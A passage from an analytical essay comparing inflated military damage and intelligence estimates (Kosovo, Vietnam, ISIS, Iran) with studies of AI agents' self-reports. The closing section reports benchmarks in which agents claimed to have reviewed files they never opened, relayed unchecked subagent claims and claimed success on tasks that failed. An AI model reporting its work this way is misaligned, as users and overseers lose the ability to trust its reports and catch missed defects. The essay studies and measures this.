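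Nardulli and colleagues explain that, to count a strike as successful, the analysts required a weapon delivered on what appeared to be a valid target. So 93 is the number of tanks NATO believed it had struck, and a struck tank might have lost a track or an engine and been working again within days. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, describes the 67 as severely damaged, which is more than this rule could establish. In June, some Pentagon speakers had claimed that 120 tanks were hit, and others that 120 were destroyed. The drop to 93 in September looks small partly because that figure also left the extent of the damage open.

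### Newsweek's case against the study

In May 2000 John Barry and Evan Thomas published "The Kosovo Cover-Up" in Newsweek. They had obtained MEAT's draft report on mobile targets and accused the Air Force of suppressing it. According to *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000), the report recorded 58 accurate strikes, while NATO had "confirmed" 744. Newsweek unfairly compared the 14 wrecked tanks with the Pentagon's 120, which also included self-propelled guns. The comparable count of wrecks was 26.

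Stephen Aubin replied in *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), published in Air Force Magazine. The magazine belonged to the Air Force Association, which promotes air power. Aubin wrote that MEAT was meant to assess how well the munitions worked, for instance whether a fuze went off at the right depth. The team's deputy leader, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Duvall, told him that its task was to examine whatever equipment remained and "not to account for successful strikes". On this view, Newsweek had mistaken MEAT's findings, which were one input to the study, for a competing count of successful strikes.

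Barry disputed this in a long exchange with Aubin in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000). He said Clark had sent the team precisely to test the Serbian claims of small losses. He also questioned how the team's 26 wrecks had become 93 tanks.

His best argument concerned the sources used to confirm pilots' reports. Corley had told reporters in September that three or more sources were available more than 85 percent of the time. But 55 percent of the accepted strikes had only one source besides the pilot's report, and Corley later conceded to Aubin that his 85 percent had referred only to the remaining 45 percent. Barry added that in just over four in ten of the single-source cases, or about 22 percent of all accepted strikes, the source was a flash picked up by an infrared satellite. If the share was the same for tanks, about 20 of the 93 were counted from only a pilot's report and a flash.

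The flash shows that a bomb exploded, which nobody doubted. The value of a second source depends on how much more often it turns up for true claims than for false ones. Suppose one claim in three is true, so the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 2. If a burning tank appears on video for 60 percent of the true claims and 5 percent of the false ones, such a video raises the odds to 6 to 1 (1 × 60 to 2 × 5). If a satellite sees a flash for 95 percent of both, the flash leaves the odds at 1 to 2. Aubin replied that wherever there was a single extra source, it was strong enough to erase all doubt. That may be true of a clear video, but he did not explain how it could be true of a flash.

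The evidence for the artillery figure was even weaker. Pilots claimed 857 hits on artillery positions, and NATO's intelligence centre thought they might have hit 341 at most. MEAT did not assess these positions, because Air Force intelligence could not confirm that the positions had held any guns. Corley's study nevertheless accepted 389, more than the intelligence centre's maximum, and Aubin's reply did not explain why.

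Barry had less support for his accusation that Corley's team padded the tank count. He wrote that the team could make a case for only 77 tanks, then reached 93 in "a final flurry" by reclassifying 16 strikes, first logged as repeat hits, as separate kills. Aubin answered that the 77 were in addition to the 26 wrecks and that ten tanks had been counted twice, so the total was 26 + 77 − 10 = 93. His account fits the breakdown NATO had published eight months before the dispute, which included 67 tanks accepted on evidence other than wrecks, the same as 77 minus 10. Even if Barry was right about the 16 strikes, reclassifying them could have been legitimate. The analysts treated any vehicle strike within two nautical miles of another as a repeat, and a circle of that radius covers 43 square kilometres, enough room for many separate tanks.

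Barry's and Aubin's figures on weapons cannot both be right unless they cover different strikes. Barry wrote that NATO had used 956 munitions, only 40 of them guided, against the tanks that pilots claimed. Aubin wrote that the Air Force credited guided weapons with 81.7 percent of the tank kills. That is 76 of 93, and 40 weapons could hardly have destroyed that many tanks.

The charge of suppression is only partly convincing. NATO had announced the 26 wrecks in September 1999, and newspapers reported them the next day. Aubin said the draft was in several archives and the Army and the GAO had seen it, though Barry denied that the GAO had. But Barry quoted a finding from the draft that contradicted NATO's briefing and is relevant to what happened to the other 67 tanks.

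### The missing wrecks

Corley said the wrecks were missing because armies clear up after a battle to repair vehicles and strip them for parts. Air crews had repeatedly told him that equipment they hit one day was gone the next. He showed reporters video of Serbian transporters carrying armoured vehicles under tarpaulins, and said there were tow marks on the ground at several sites. Grant added that the Serbs had until 20 June to leave Kosovo and brought in about a hundred heavy transporters to move tanks. MEAT started work in early July, so the newest sites were about four weeks old and the oldest more than three months.

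The team's draft, as Barry quoted it, reported "no evidence of equipment removal", such as tracks left by transporters or by the tanks that armies use for towing. Nardulli and colleagues also report that the team found no drag marks. Barry wrote that the craters contained no debris, and asked why anyone would have cleaned them up. The hundred transporters are ambiguous evidence because armies also use them to carry undamaged tanks over long distances.

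Aubin was right that an empty site is weak evidence about a single tank, but 67 empty sites together are much stronger evidence. If the Serbs had removed 67 tanks, and each removal had a 5 percent chance of leaving a trace that the team would notice, the chance of finding no trace anywhere would be 0.95 to the power of 67, or about 3 percent. At 2 percent per tank, it would be 26 percent. This calculation is too simple because it treats the sites as independent, when a few weeks of rain and traffic could have erased the marks at many of them at once. Still, the removal argument requires that a team looking for traces had almost no chance of seeing any.

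The timing of the strikes also weakens it. Grant's own figures show that NATO had validated hits on only 11 tanks by 30 April. The other 82 came in the last six weeks of the war. Most of the sites were therefore one or two months old when the team began, and few were as old as three months.

Mount Pastrik, near the Albanian border, was probably the best test. In late May the KLA attacked there and forced the Yugoslavs to fight in the open, which gave NATO's aircraft the concentrated targets they had lacked. B-52s bombed the area. When a reporter asked in September what the bombers had hit, Clark turned to a pilot, who said that "quite a few vehicles were destroyed". MEAT searched the area extensively and found no wrecks or fragments.

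Nardulli and colleagues accept that the team may have missed some wrecks and that the Serbs may have removed others, but they doubt that either happened often. The Yugoslavs had few heavy transporters in Kosovo during the war, and moving a tank on one exposed both vehicles to attack. They seem to have had little reason to take that risk for a tank beyond repair. Nardulli and colleagues think it more likely that many bombs missed by enough to leave a tank unharmed, or did damage that its crew could fix on the spot.

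At places where pilots had reported tanks or carriers, MEAT found many other destroyed vehicles, both military and civilian, and concluded that the pilots had misidentified some of them. The Serbs also built fake guns and painted false roads, and some bombs hit decoys, though it is unclear how many. NATO identified 9 decoys among the 181 tank claims and 25 among the 1,102 strikes of all kinds that it accepted. Those are minimum figures, since a bombed decoy made of light materials might leave little to find a month later.

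### A pilot returns to his targets

Phil Haun flew 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10 and made 73 attacks. In May 2010 he went back and visited six of the attack sites to compare his mission reports with what local people remembered. He chose places near main roads, partly because unexploded bombs made others unsafe, so he could not visit the areas where the Serbs had put many of their decoys.

On 8 April 1999 Haun had fired a guided missile at what he took for a self-propelled gun in a small convoy, and had seen a large secondary explosion. Two brothers in the village told him that the gun had burned completely and that the Serbs, or NATO's peacekeepers after the war, had towed away the other vehicles hit that day. Haun doubted their count of Serbian dead, but the rest of their account matched his report. He also noticed that of the vehicles he had attacked, the Serbs had abandoned only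 those he hit in the last days of the war. These first-hand observations support Corley's argument that the Serbs removed vehicles, although they cover only one pilot's targets.

The other case he describes in detail went wrong. On 12 May he found a long metal building with muddy tracks leading to it from earth banks like those Serbian crews dug to shelter tanks. Intelligence had placed tanks in the village, and the day before, other A-10s had attacked a building where a drone had seen 20 hidden military vehicles. Haun got permission and bombed the building, and two Turkish F-16s followed. It burned with yellowish-green smoke like the smoke the other pilots had reported. For eleven years he believed that he had destroyed Serbian armour, until the family who owned the building told him that the Serbs had kept tanks in it but had left the day before. He had killed the family's 60 sheep and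 burned their tractor and car while the elderly couple were in the house next door.

Every sign that Haun relied on was accurate but a day out of date. A second source might not have caught the mistake, because a satellite would have recorded a flash, a photograph would have shown a burned building where tanks had been, and an informant could truthfully have said that the Serbs used the building. Haun concludes that his reports were correct wherever he had seen the target himself, and wrong in the one case where he had inferred it.

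MEAT depended on pilots like Haun to know where to look. He briefed the team before it left for Kosovo, but his aircraft had no satellite navigation, and he had worked out target positions by hand on old paper maps. The team may have found some sites empty because it was searching the wrong field. It would also have missed any tank that a pilot had hit without realising it, unless the tank happened to be near a site the team was searching.

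Haun thinks that tanks were the wrong thing to count, though he does not claim that the attacks on the Yugoslav army worked. Well-aimed air strikes should make an enemy hide its tanks, which leaves fewer to hit, so a low count could mean either failure or success. Clark argued similarly in September that NATO had kept the enemy's heavy weapons hidden and ineffective. But Serbian forces did not need tanks to terrorise unarmed villagers. They drove from village to village in civilian cars, and the number of Yugoslav troops in Kosovo more than tripled during the bombing.

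### What Yugoslavia declared

Yugoslavia's own arms declarations provide a check on the counts that doesn't depend on pilots' reports or wrecks. In 1996 Yugoslavia had signed an arms control agreement that limited its heavy weapons, required it to declare its stocks every year, and gave the other parties the right to inspect them. Nardulli and colleagues compare the declarations for 1 January 1999 and 1 January 2000, before and after the war.

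| | January 1999 | January 2000 | Change | Wrecks found by MEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,025 | 1,016 | −9 | 14 |
| Armoured carriers | 787 | 767 | −20 | 18 |
| Artillery, including self-propelled guns | 1,246 | 1,210 | −36 | 32 |
| Mortars | 2,167 | 2,188 | +21 | none listed |

The declarations are much closer to the ground team's results than to NATO's figures of 93, 153 and 389. But replacements can hide losses, as with North Vietnam's trucks, and Yugoslavia could have taken vehicles out of storage or repaired captured ones. A damaged tank awaiting repair would presumably still have counted. Nardulli and colleagues also mention doubts about whether the second declaration was honest, and say the data cannot substitute for a damage assessment.

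MEAT found 14 wrecked tanks, five more than the drop Yugoslavia declared, and 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, although Yugoslavia declared only one fewer of the single self-propelled type it listed. Either Yugoslavia had replaced some losses, or some wrecks were of types the agreement did not cover, or the declaration was wrong. The declaration therefore cannot serve as a count of what NATO destroyed, but it makes very large losses less likely, because Yugoslavia would have had to replace or repair them within seven months, or hide them from countries that could send inspectors. It also contradicts Pavkovic, who had admitted losing 6 armoured carriers shortly before his government declared 20 fewer.

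### Which figures the evidence supports

The evidence suggests that NATO destroyed at least 26 tanks and self-propelled guns, probably not many more, and struck a larger number, possibly as many as 93. Nardulli and colleagues conclude that the damage was "relatively modest" and that few weapons were likely to have been destroyed beyond repair. They were writing for the Army, which had an interest in showing that aircraft alone could not defeat an army. But Lambeth's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), written for the Air Force in a series of studies that Corley's own office had requested, still described the effort against troops in the field as "largely failed".

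The Pentagon's June figures give claim ratios of 4.6 for tanks, 12 for armoured carriers and 22 for artillery and mortars when compared with the wrecks alone. All three ratios are between 1.1 and 1.5 when compared with NATO's September study. The wreck ratios are too high, because the Serbs must have removed some wrecks, and the others are too low if Cohen meant literally that the weapons were destroyed. If the Serbs hauled away one ruined tank for every one they left behind, the ratio for tanks would be 2.3, the same as for the three Republican Guard divisions in 1991. The range for artillery is too wide for any single figure to be very useful. Guns and mortars are small and easy to tow, and nobody established how many of the bombed positions had contained one.

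A ground survey like MEAT's is good at setting a minimum number of kills, since a burned-out tank is strong evidence. It is much less reliable for setting a maximum, because an empty site can mean that the bomb missed, that it hit a decoy, that the enemy towed the wreck away, or that the team was looking in the wrong place. A team sent to learn how bombs had performed would have had little reason to work out which explanation applied at each site, since it needed damaged targets to study. It is also unclear how many claims the team checked. The 429 locations it visited seem ample for 181 tank claims, but would cover under a quarter of the 1,955 reports if each had its own location.

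The best opportunity to set a maximum for the number of tanks destroyed was the withdrawal, when Yugoslav units had about eleven days to drive out of Kosovo along known roads. Barry wrote that NATO's analysts had watched perhaps 90 percent of it in overhead images and seen only a few damaged vehicles. But Nardulli and colleagues report that nobody counted the equipment as it crossed into the rest of Serbia. Subtracting the number of tanks that left from a sound estimate of the number that had been there would have set a maximum, as the UN's count of 19 surviving Scud launchers did for launcher losses.

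## Pressure on the people who assess results

UN inspectors disproved the Scud claims by counting the launchers that Iraq had left. The equivalent check on the Vietnam body count was an estimate of how many enemy fighters remained. Infantry battalions reported the dead and MACV intelligence analysts in Saigon estimated enemy strength, but both answered to General Westmoreland, who in 1967 needed to show that the war was going well.

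### The 297,000 ceiling

The analysts kept an "order of battle", a list of enemy units with the estimated strength of each. They also estimated the number of support troops, village guerrillas, part-time militia and political cadre, the communist officials who ran villages and organised the war there. Moïse considers the figure for regular combat units fairly reliable and the others hardly worth calling guesses. MACV put the political cadre at 39,175 in January 1966 and still used that exact figure in September 1967. It raised its figure for guerrillas and militia to 112,760 in May 1966, then left it unchanged through more than a year of heavy fighting.

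MACV's own analysts knew these numbers were too low. By May 1967 Major General Joseph McChristian, Westmoreland's intelligence chief, was ready to double the figure for political cadre and raise the one for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Together the changes would have added at least 95,000 people to an official total of about 292,000. Westmoreland worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, so he blocked the revision and ordered a review.

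That summer the CIA, which thought the total was nearer 500,000, pressed MACV to change its figure. McChristian's successor, Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total above the 297,000 the press already had. The lowest figures the analysts could argue for added up to well over 400,000. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, the CIA's own history of the dispute, records that Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the order of battle section, told a CIA analyst in July that he agreed with the estimate of 500,000, but "our hands are tied; this is a command position".

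The analysts could not get their estimates under the ceiling, so their superiors changed what they counted. On 20 August General Abrams, then Westmoreland's deputy, cabled Washington that including the militia would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. "We have been projecting an image of success," he wrote, and he recommended leaving the militia out because reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from the increase. MACV reported a total of 295,840 in its September summary. In October it dropped both the militia and the political cadre, and the total fell to 235,852, although the analysts had raised their estimates for guerrillas and support troops in the same revision.

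MACV had reasons to leave the militia out of its estimate of enemy combat strength. They were part-time, hard to classify and poorly documented, and MACV's officers argued that they mattered little to the enemy's war effort. The CIA replied that the Viet Cong often gave them combat tasks. Analysts could reasonably have chosen either definition of combat strength, but the cables show that MACV's leaders chose theirs largely for its effect on the headline total. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme under Westmoreland, objected to any number for the irregulars because it "would produce a politically unacceptable total over 400,000".

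### Why the CIA gave way

In September the CIA's director, Richard Helms, sent George Carver, his special assistant for Vietnam, to Saigon to negotiate. Carver's team found large gaps in MACV's evidence but could not persuade its officers. He cabled home that the officers were "obviously under orders" and that the order came from Westmoreland. Colonel Daniel Graham, who led the defence of MACV's figures, admitted years later that "of course" he had not believed them.

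On 14 September Carver conceded, accepting a military total of 249,000, a separate figure of 85,000 for political cadre, and no figure for the irregulars. People who took part disagree about whether Helms ordered him to back down. Helms said in 1992 that he recalled no such order, but that Carver knew an agreement was necessary and that it "didn't mean a damn" which figures they agreed on. According to the CIA's history, Helms was also in a more important dispute with the military over whether bombing North Vietnam was working, and had good reason to avoid a second one.

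Nobody at MACV could fire Carver or write his efficiency report, but his director wanted an agreed number and had to keep working with the generals and the White House. In November the intelligence agencies sent the president a joint estimate of at most 208,000 enemy troops, compared with 285,000 to 305,000 in the estimate of July 1966. The agencies explained in the text that the categories had changed and that the enemy's whole organisation was considerably larger, but they put the smaller number in the conclusions at the front.

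Carver defended the bargain for years. He argued that the enemy could not follow up its offensive of early 1968, and that this showed the agreed figures were about right. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analysts, thought it would have been dishonest to insist on a higher figure that rested on "spongy" evidence. Smith had a point, since the CIA's own estimates ran from 500,000 to 600,000 and nobody had counted the militia. Carver's argument is weaker. Moïse describes 21 weeks of unbroken heavy combat from late January to late June 1968, when an average of 403 Americans died each week, and thinks the enemy's unacknowledged strength helps explain how it kept going.

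### Before the Tet Offensive

In August 1967 Davidson told his officers that the figures for combat strength, and especially for guerrillas, "must take a steady and significant downward trend". He said he was convinced this reflected the enemy's true condition. The pressure then spread from the disputed categories to North Vietnamese regulars, the category analysts could measure best. Within months, Moïse writes, analysts faced pressure to keep that estimate low too, just as regulars were pouring down the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

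The communists attacked cities and bases across South Vietnam at the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday. MACV's order of battle for 31 January showed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. A month later its analysts quietly raised the figure for that date to 77,800. By July they put it at 93,501, which meant the original estimate had missed about 38,000 men, or 40 percent of the force.

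Some of that error was innocent. Analysts always learned of new units late, and new units had been arriving quickly, so even a headquarters with no stake in the answer would have published too low a number in January. The evidence does not show how many of the 38,000 MACV missed because of delay and how many because of pressure. Moïse thinks an honest count might have led people to take warnings of an offensive more seriously. One such warning came in December, when the CIA's Saigon station reported that captured enemy documents called for coordinated attacks throughout the country. Carver told the White House not to read that report as the agency's considered view.

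### Why the hamlet grades held up better

The officers who could influence a hamlet's grade in the Hamlet Evaluation System were often responsible for progress there, whereas MACV's strength estimates at least came from specialists who had not fought the battles. Moïse nevertheless judges the hamlet grades more realistic than both the strength estimates and the body count.

The grades were inflated, but they still fell after the Tet Offensive. The share of graded hamlets under reasonable government control dropped from 45 percent in January 1968 to 40 percent in May. The number of ungraded hamlets rose from 916 to 1,160, probably because nobody had evaluated them, so the real loss may have been larger.

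Suppose officers always rate their areas 10 points too high. If true control falls from 45 to 35 percent, they report a fall from 55 to 45. The level is wrong, but a general reading the reports can still see that he is losing ground, and roughly how much. Now suppose a headquarters will not publish an enemy strength above 297,000. It publishes 297,000 whether its analysts believe the truth is 300,000, 400,000 or 600,000, so the general cannot tell from the figure whether the enemy is growing.

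The bias in the hamlet grades was not constant, as pressure for good grades could grow from month to month. The list of hamlets was also biased. Where the Viet Cong controlled a community completely, the government might not recognise it as a hamlet, which left it out of the count of enemy-held places. After the first report, the Americans found hundreds of missing hamlets and added them. This made the results look worse, the opposite of what MACV did with the militia.

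The difference probably arose because the national figure for hamlets came from thousands of separate grades, and no one had told the advisers in advance what that figure had to be.

### Reporting on the Islamic State

Pressure is harder to prove without a written ceiling. In June 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, and that summer the United States began a campaign against it with the Iraqi army as its partner on the ground. In May 2015 an analyst working for US Central Command (CENTCOM) complained that senior intelligence officers were imposing a false story in which Iraqi forces were doing well and the Islamic State was struggling. A second analyst made similar accusations, and both described many changes to reports, often small ones, rather than one order.

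The Pentagon's inspector general investigated with a team of more than 30 people. Its acting head, Glenn Fine, summarised the results for Congress in *Department of Defense Office of Inspector General Report of Investigation on Allegations* (2017). The team interviewed 120 witnesses, searched 17 million files, and compared a random sample of 140 finished intelligence products with their first drafts to see whether the edits made the Islamic State look weaker or the Iraqi forces stronger.

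The team did not find that anyone had falsified intelligence, or that leaders had distorted it systematically or on purpose. Over the whole period the edits did not lean significantly in either direction, although from October 2014 to January 2015 more of them made the Islamic State look weaker than stronger. Some intelligence officials elsewhere in the government found CENTCOM's products somewhat more optimistic than their own, but none called them unreasonable.

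Almost half of the analysts who gave an opinion still believed that their leaders were skewing the intelligence. Fine attributed much of this belief to heavier editing, a punishing workload and leaders who did not explain their changes. The full report, quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Pentagon Report*, also concluded that CENTCOM's products were "generally more positive" about the effect of the Iraqi forces than the analysts' own assessments.

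These findings are more consistent than they seem. Analysts complained, among other things, that bad news needed more proof than good news. Suppose an editor receives 50 reports of Iraqi success and 50 of Iraqi failure, all of them true. If the editor asks for extra sources only for the failures, 45 of the successes and 25 of the failures might get through. Then 64 percent of the reports that readers see are positive, compared with 50 percent of those the editor received, and an investigator looking for false statements finds none. The comparison of drafts with final versions could detect this kind of filter, but not if analysts had learned to leave bad news out of their drafts.

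The leaders also had a reasonable defence. They wanted reports to include what American officers working with Iraqi units had seen, because those officers sometimes knew more than an analyst at a desk. But the same officers were advising and training the Iraqi forces, so their own success was in question. Fine noted that intelligence staff did not normally have to assess friendly forces, and that doing so brought them into conflict with operational commanders.

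He made 29 recommendations, including one that analysts should routinely set out alternative explanations. CENTCOM's commander accepted that the command could improve, and pointed out that the investigators had not substantiated the allegations. The chairmen of the House committees read the report differently, calling the analysts' perception of distortion "understandable and widespread", according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Clears CENTCOM Intel Officers of ‘Cooking the Books’* (2017).

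### The assessment of Iran's nuclear sites

On 22 June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and within hours President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) finished a preliminary assessment the next day, and its contents leaked on 24 June. *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran’s nuclear…* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025) reported its main findings from two people who knew them. The DIA thought Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were largely intact and that Iran had moved at least some of its enriched uranium before the attack. It also thought the bombs had collapsed the entrance to Fordo, the most deeply buried site, but had not destroyed the underground halls.

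The White House press secretary called this "flat-out wrong", arguing that everyone knows what happens when fourteen 30,000-pound bombs land perfectly on their targets. That argument infers the damage from the delivery, as a pilot does when he sees a flash and reports a destroyed tank. General Caine was more careful. Good Morning America's *Trump admin launches full court press defending Iran* (2025) reports that he said the bombs had guided to their aim points and exploded as designed, but declined to give a detailed damage assessment. He said the armed forces left that to the intelligence agencies because "we don't grade our own homework".

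Defense Secretary Hegseth's criticism of the leak was partly sound. In his 26 June briefing, transcribed by Iran Watch, he pointed out that the DIA wrote its assessment a day and a half after the strikes, had low confidence in it, had not coordinated it with other agencies, and said in it that a proper judgment needed weeks of data. These are reasons to be cautious about the leaked estimate of "a few months", and equally about "obliterated", which the president had said with even less evidence. Hegseth conceded that nobody had been inside Fordo to look (Breaking Defense, 2025).

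The CIA may have had better evidence. On 25 June its director, John Ratcliffe, said that a historically reliable source had provided new intelligence that several key Iranian nuclear facilities were destroyed and would take years to rebuild (CIA, *Statement from Director John Ratcliffe about Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2025). Outside assessors do sometimes underestimate damage, as the CIA probably did with Iraqi tanks in 1991. But Ratcliffe's statement was selective too. Just Security notes that officials citing new information did not disclose how good the source's access was or whether anything corroborated the information.

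The two agencies were also measuring partly different things. Rebuilding a wrecked plant can take years, but a country that has saved its uranium and centrifuges might resume enrichment in a small secret plant within months. Vice President JD Vance defined success as Iran losing the ability to turn its uranium into a weapon, even if it still held all 408.6 kilograms of its most enriched stock. Under the UN nuclear agency's rule of thumb, that is enough for nine bombs if enriched further. These different definitions only partly explain the disagreement, because the DIA and the White House also disagreed about whether the underground halls at Fordo had survived.

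On 22 August Hegseth removed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025) reports that the Pentagon gave no reason. The same day, Hegseth dismissed two admirals who had nothing to do with the assessment, and he had already removed several other senior officers, so the timing does not prove a connection. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the firing showed a habit of treating intelligence as "a loyalty test".

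Even if Hegseth had an unrelated reason, Kruse's successors cannot know that. They can see that the agency contradicted the president in June and lost its director in August, much as officers in Vietnam could see that General Ewell had the highest body count and was then promoted. Caine was right that the pilots did not assess their own strikes, but the agency that assessed them belongs to the Defense Department, and the secretary who had called the strikes a historic success could dismiss its director.

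### The record low that wasn't

During the 2026 war with Iran, the disagreement was over a number that needed almost no interpretation. On 31 March, a week before the ceasefire, Hegseth told reporters that Iran had launched fewer missiles and drones in the past 24 hours than in any other 24 hours since the war began, and he offered this as evidence that the strikes were wearing Iran down.

*Hegseth’s claims about Iran war contradict reality, officials say*, a Washington Post report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes administration officials who said that launches had been lower on 14, 15 and 22 March and that internal documents contradicted Hegseth. The officials were anonymous and the documents remain unpublished. Counts can also differ depending on when a 24-hour period starts and which launches are included, but a different starting hour is unlikely to explain lower counts on three separate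 days. Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs a Washington think tank and compiles launch reports from governments in the region, also found lower numbers in mid-March.

The Pentagon's spokesman, asked about the story, called the scrutiny of Hegseth "lies and propaganda" and did not address the discrepancy. The White House said the president had always had the full picture.

If the officials' account is right, the people counting launches did their work properly and nobody made them change it. The error arose between their documents and the public briefings. That is less damaging than what happened at MACV, where the ceiling distorted the classified estimates that the president received, but only if the president reads the documents. One administration official thought the president was relying on Hegseth instead, and "repeating misleading information" as a result.

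## How often AI agents report work they did not do

An AI agent's report is easier to check than a pilot's claim to have destroyed a tank, because the software that runs the agent can record every command it issues and all the text it takes in. In 2026, several teams compared agents' reports with these records, mostly for agents that write or review code.

The records can show that a report is false but usually not why. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened may have lost track of what it had done. These studies do not measure whether any model meant to deceive.

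### Reviews of files the agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test that gives an agent a folder of 100 to 519 files and asks for a one-page brief. The five assignments are two security reviews, a decision on whether a payments program is ready for release, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan for a software team. Each prompt also asks the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

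The assignments are long but feasible. No tool is broken, and for the eight commercial models the largest folder fills at most 76 percent of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Smyth and colleagues also tested four models that their developers publish for anyone to run. Each of the twelve models attempted each assignment 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three that involved code. This left 1,140 runs.

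| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agent left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9 percent). In 622 of those (80.4 percent), its report misled the user, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the unopened files. That share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

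In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and reported reading all 240 in full. Other reports were true but misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them. In one of its honest runs, Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest group it had skipped.

### How the test counts a file as opened

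Smyth and colleagues used a lenient rule that counts a file as "touched" if one of the model's tools returned at least one line found in no other file, so a single keyword search can be enough. One run of GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proof files but read only 57 percent of their lines, then reported that it had read them all. The test counts that run as a complete review. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8 percent read less than half of the lines, so a stricter rule would have classified more reports as false.

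In the silent cases, the agent left out something the user had requested, because the prompt asked how it scoped its review. A critic could object that a good reviewer may skip irrelevant files and that a one-page brief has little room to list them. Without the silent cases, agents still made an explicit false claim in 52.8 percent of incomplete reviews.

A program measured which files each agent had touched. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of touched and untouched files and decided whether the report claimed full coverage, admitted a gap or failed to mention it. Smyth and colleagues had the model judge all 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1 percent of them. This consistency doesn't establish that the verdicts were correct. Most of the inconsistent verdicts differed over whether a misleading report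 made a false claim or left out the gap, which does not affect the 80.4 percent.

The bigger limit is the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues used only five, which they refined by testing mainly on Claude Opus. They made the folders large and scattered the evidence partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce overclaiming. The 67.9 percent figure therefore applies to demanding reviews and is probably too high for everyday requests.

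### What the false claims concealed

The researchers planted one to four defects in each folder, such as a payments program that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that touched every file.

The false claim did not cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8 percent of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users knew that someone still had to check the rest.

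OverclaimBench also gives a rough ratio of claimed to completed full reviews. Agents completed 366 and falsely claimed another 409. If every agent that touched all the files also claimed a full review, agents claimed 775 in total, a ratio of 2.1, which is close to the 2.3 for Iraqi tanks in the three Republican Guard divisions. The judge did not record how many of the 366 made that claim, and if none did, the ratio would be 1.1.

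Smyth and colleagues then tested whether it helps to have agents delegate to subagents, other model instances that do part of the work and report back. In 1,200 more runs with six models, they required subagents in half and forbade them in the other half. Requiring them cut the share of incomplete reviews from 57 to 32.5 percent. Among the incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent, mainly because of the Claude models. Misleading reports still fell from 46 to about 30 percent of all runs.

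An agent that relays its subagents' reports is like a battalion that adds up its patrols' figures. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them.

### Claims of success after a failed task

An agent can do real work and report success when it has failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success" and detects it by comparing the agent's claim with the final state of the software it was supposed to change. For example, an airline's agent might convincingly tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund.

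Advani used recorded runs from two existing tests. In one, AppWorld, agents work with simulated email, payment and shopping apps and finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Of 1,879 failed runs in which the agent gave a verdict, it wrote "success" in 1,425, or 75.8 percent. This count excludes two agent designs that wrote "success" whenever they finished. The models were old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure may not describe current ones.

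The other test, tau2-bench, simulates customer service and covered newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed task for phrases that claim success or admit failure, and a human check of 200 cases agreed with 91.5 percent of the labels. Agents falsely claimed success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 47 percent of failed retail tasks. Across models, the rate ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but its reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

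In the telecom tasks, only 3 percent of failures were false successes. The simulated customer in those tasks could also see and change the state of the device, so a false claim was easier to catch. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one set of tasks and 15 cases.

These percentages are all shares of failures, so on their own they are little help in judging how far to trust an agent's report of success. That also depends on how often agents fail, as it did for the hypothetical bomber crews. The table counts every successful run as a claimed success and leaves out AppWorld runs without a verdict.

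| | Customer service (tau2-bench) | Personal apps (AppWorld) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 8,146 | 589 |
| Tasks failed | 1,730 | 1,879 |
| Failures reported as successes | 616 | 1,425 |
| Claim ratio | 1.08 | 3.4 |

A user who believed every report of success would be wrong about 7 percent of the time in customer service and 71 percent of the time with the apps. Most of the gap comes from the difficulty of the tasks. If the customer-service agents had claimed success after 75.8 percent of their failures, as the app agents did, their claim ratio would still have been only 1.16. If the app agents had claimed success after 35.6 percent of their failures, the customer-service rate, their ratio would have been 2.1. An agent whose reports are reliable on easy work can therefore be unreliable on harder work, even if it claims success after the same share of its failures.

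### Reports from real coding sessions

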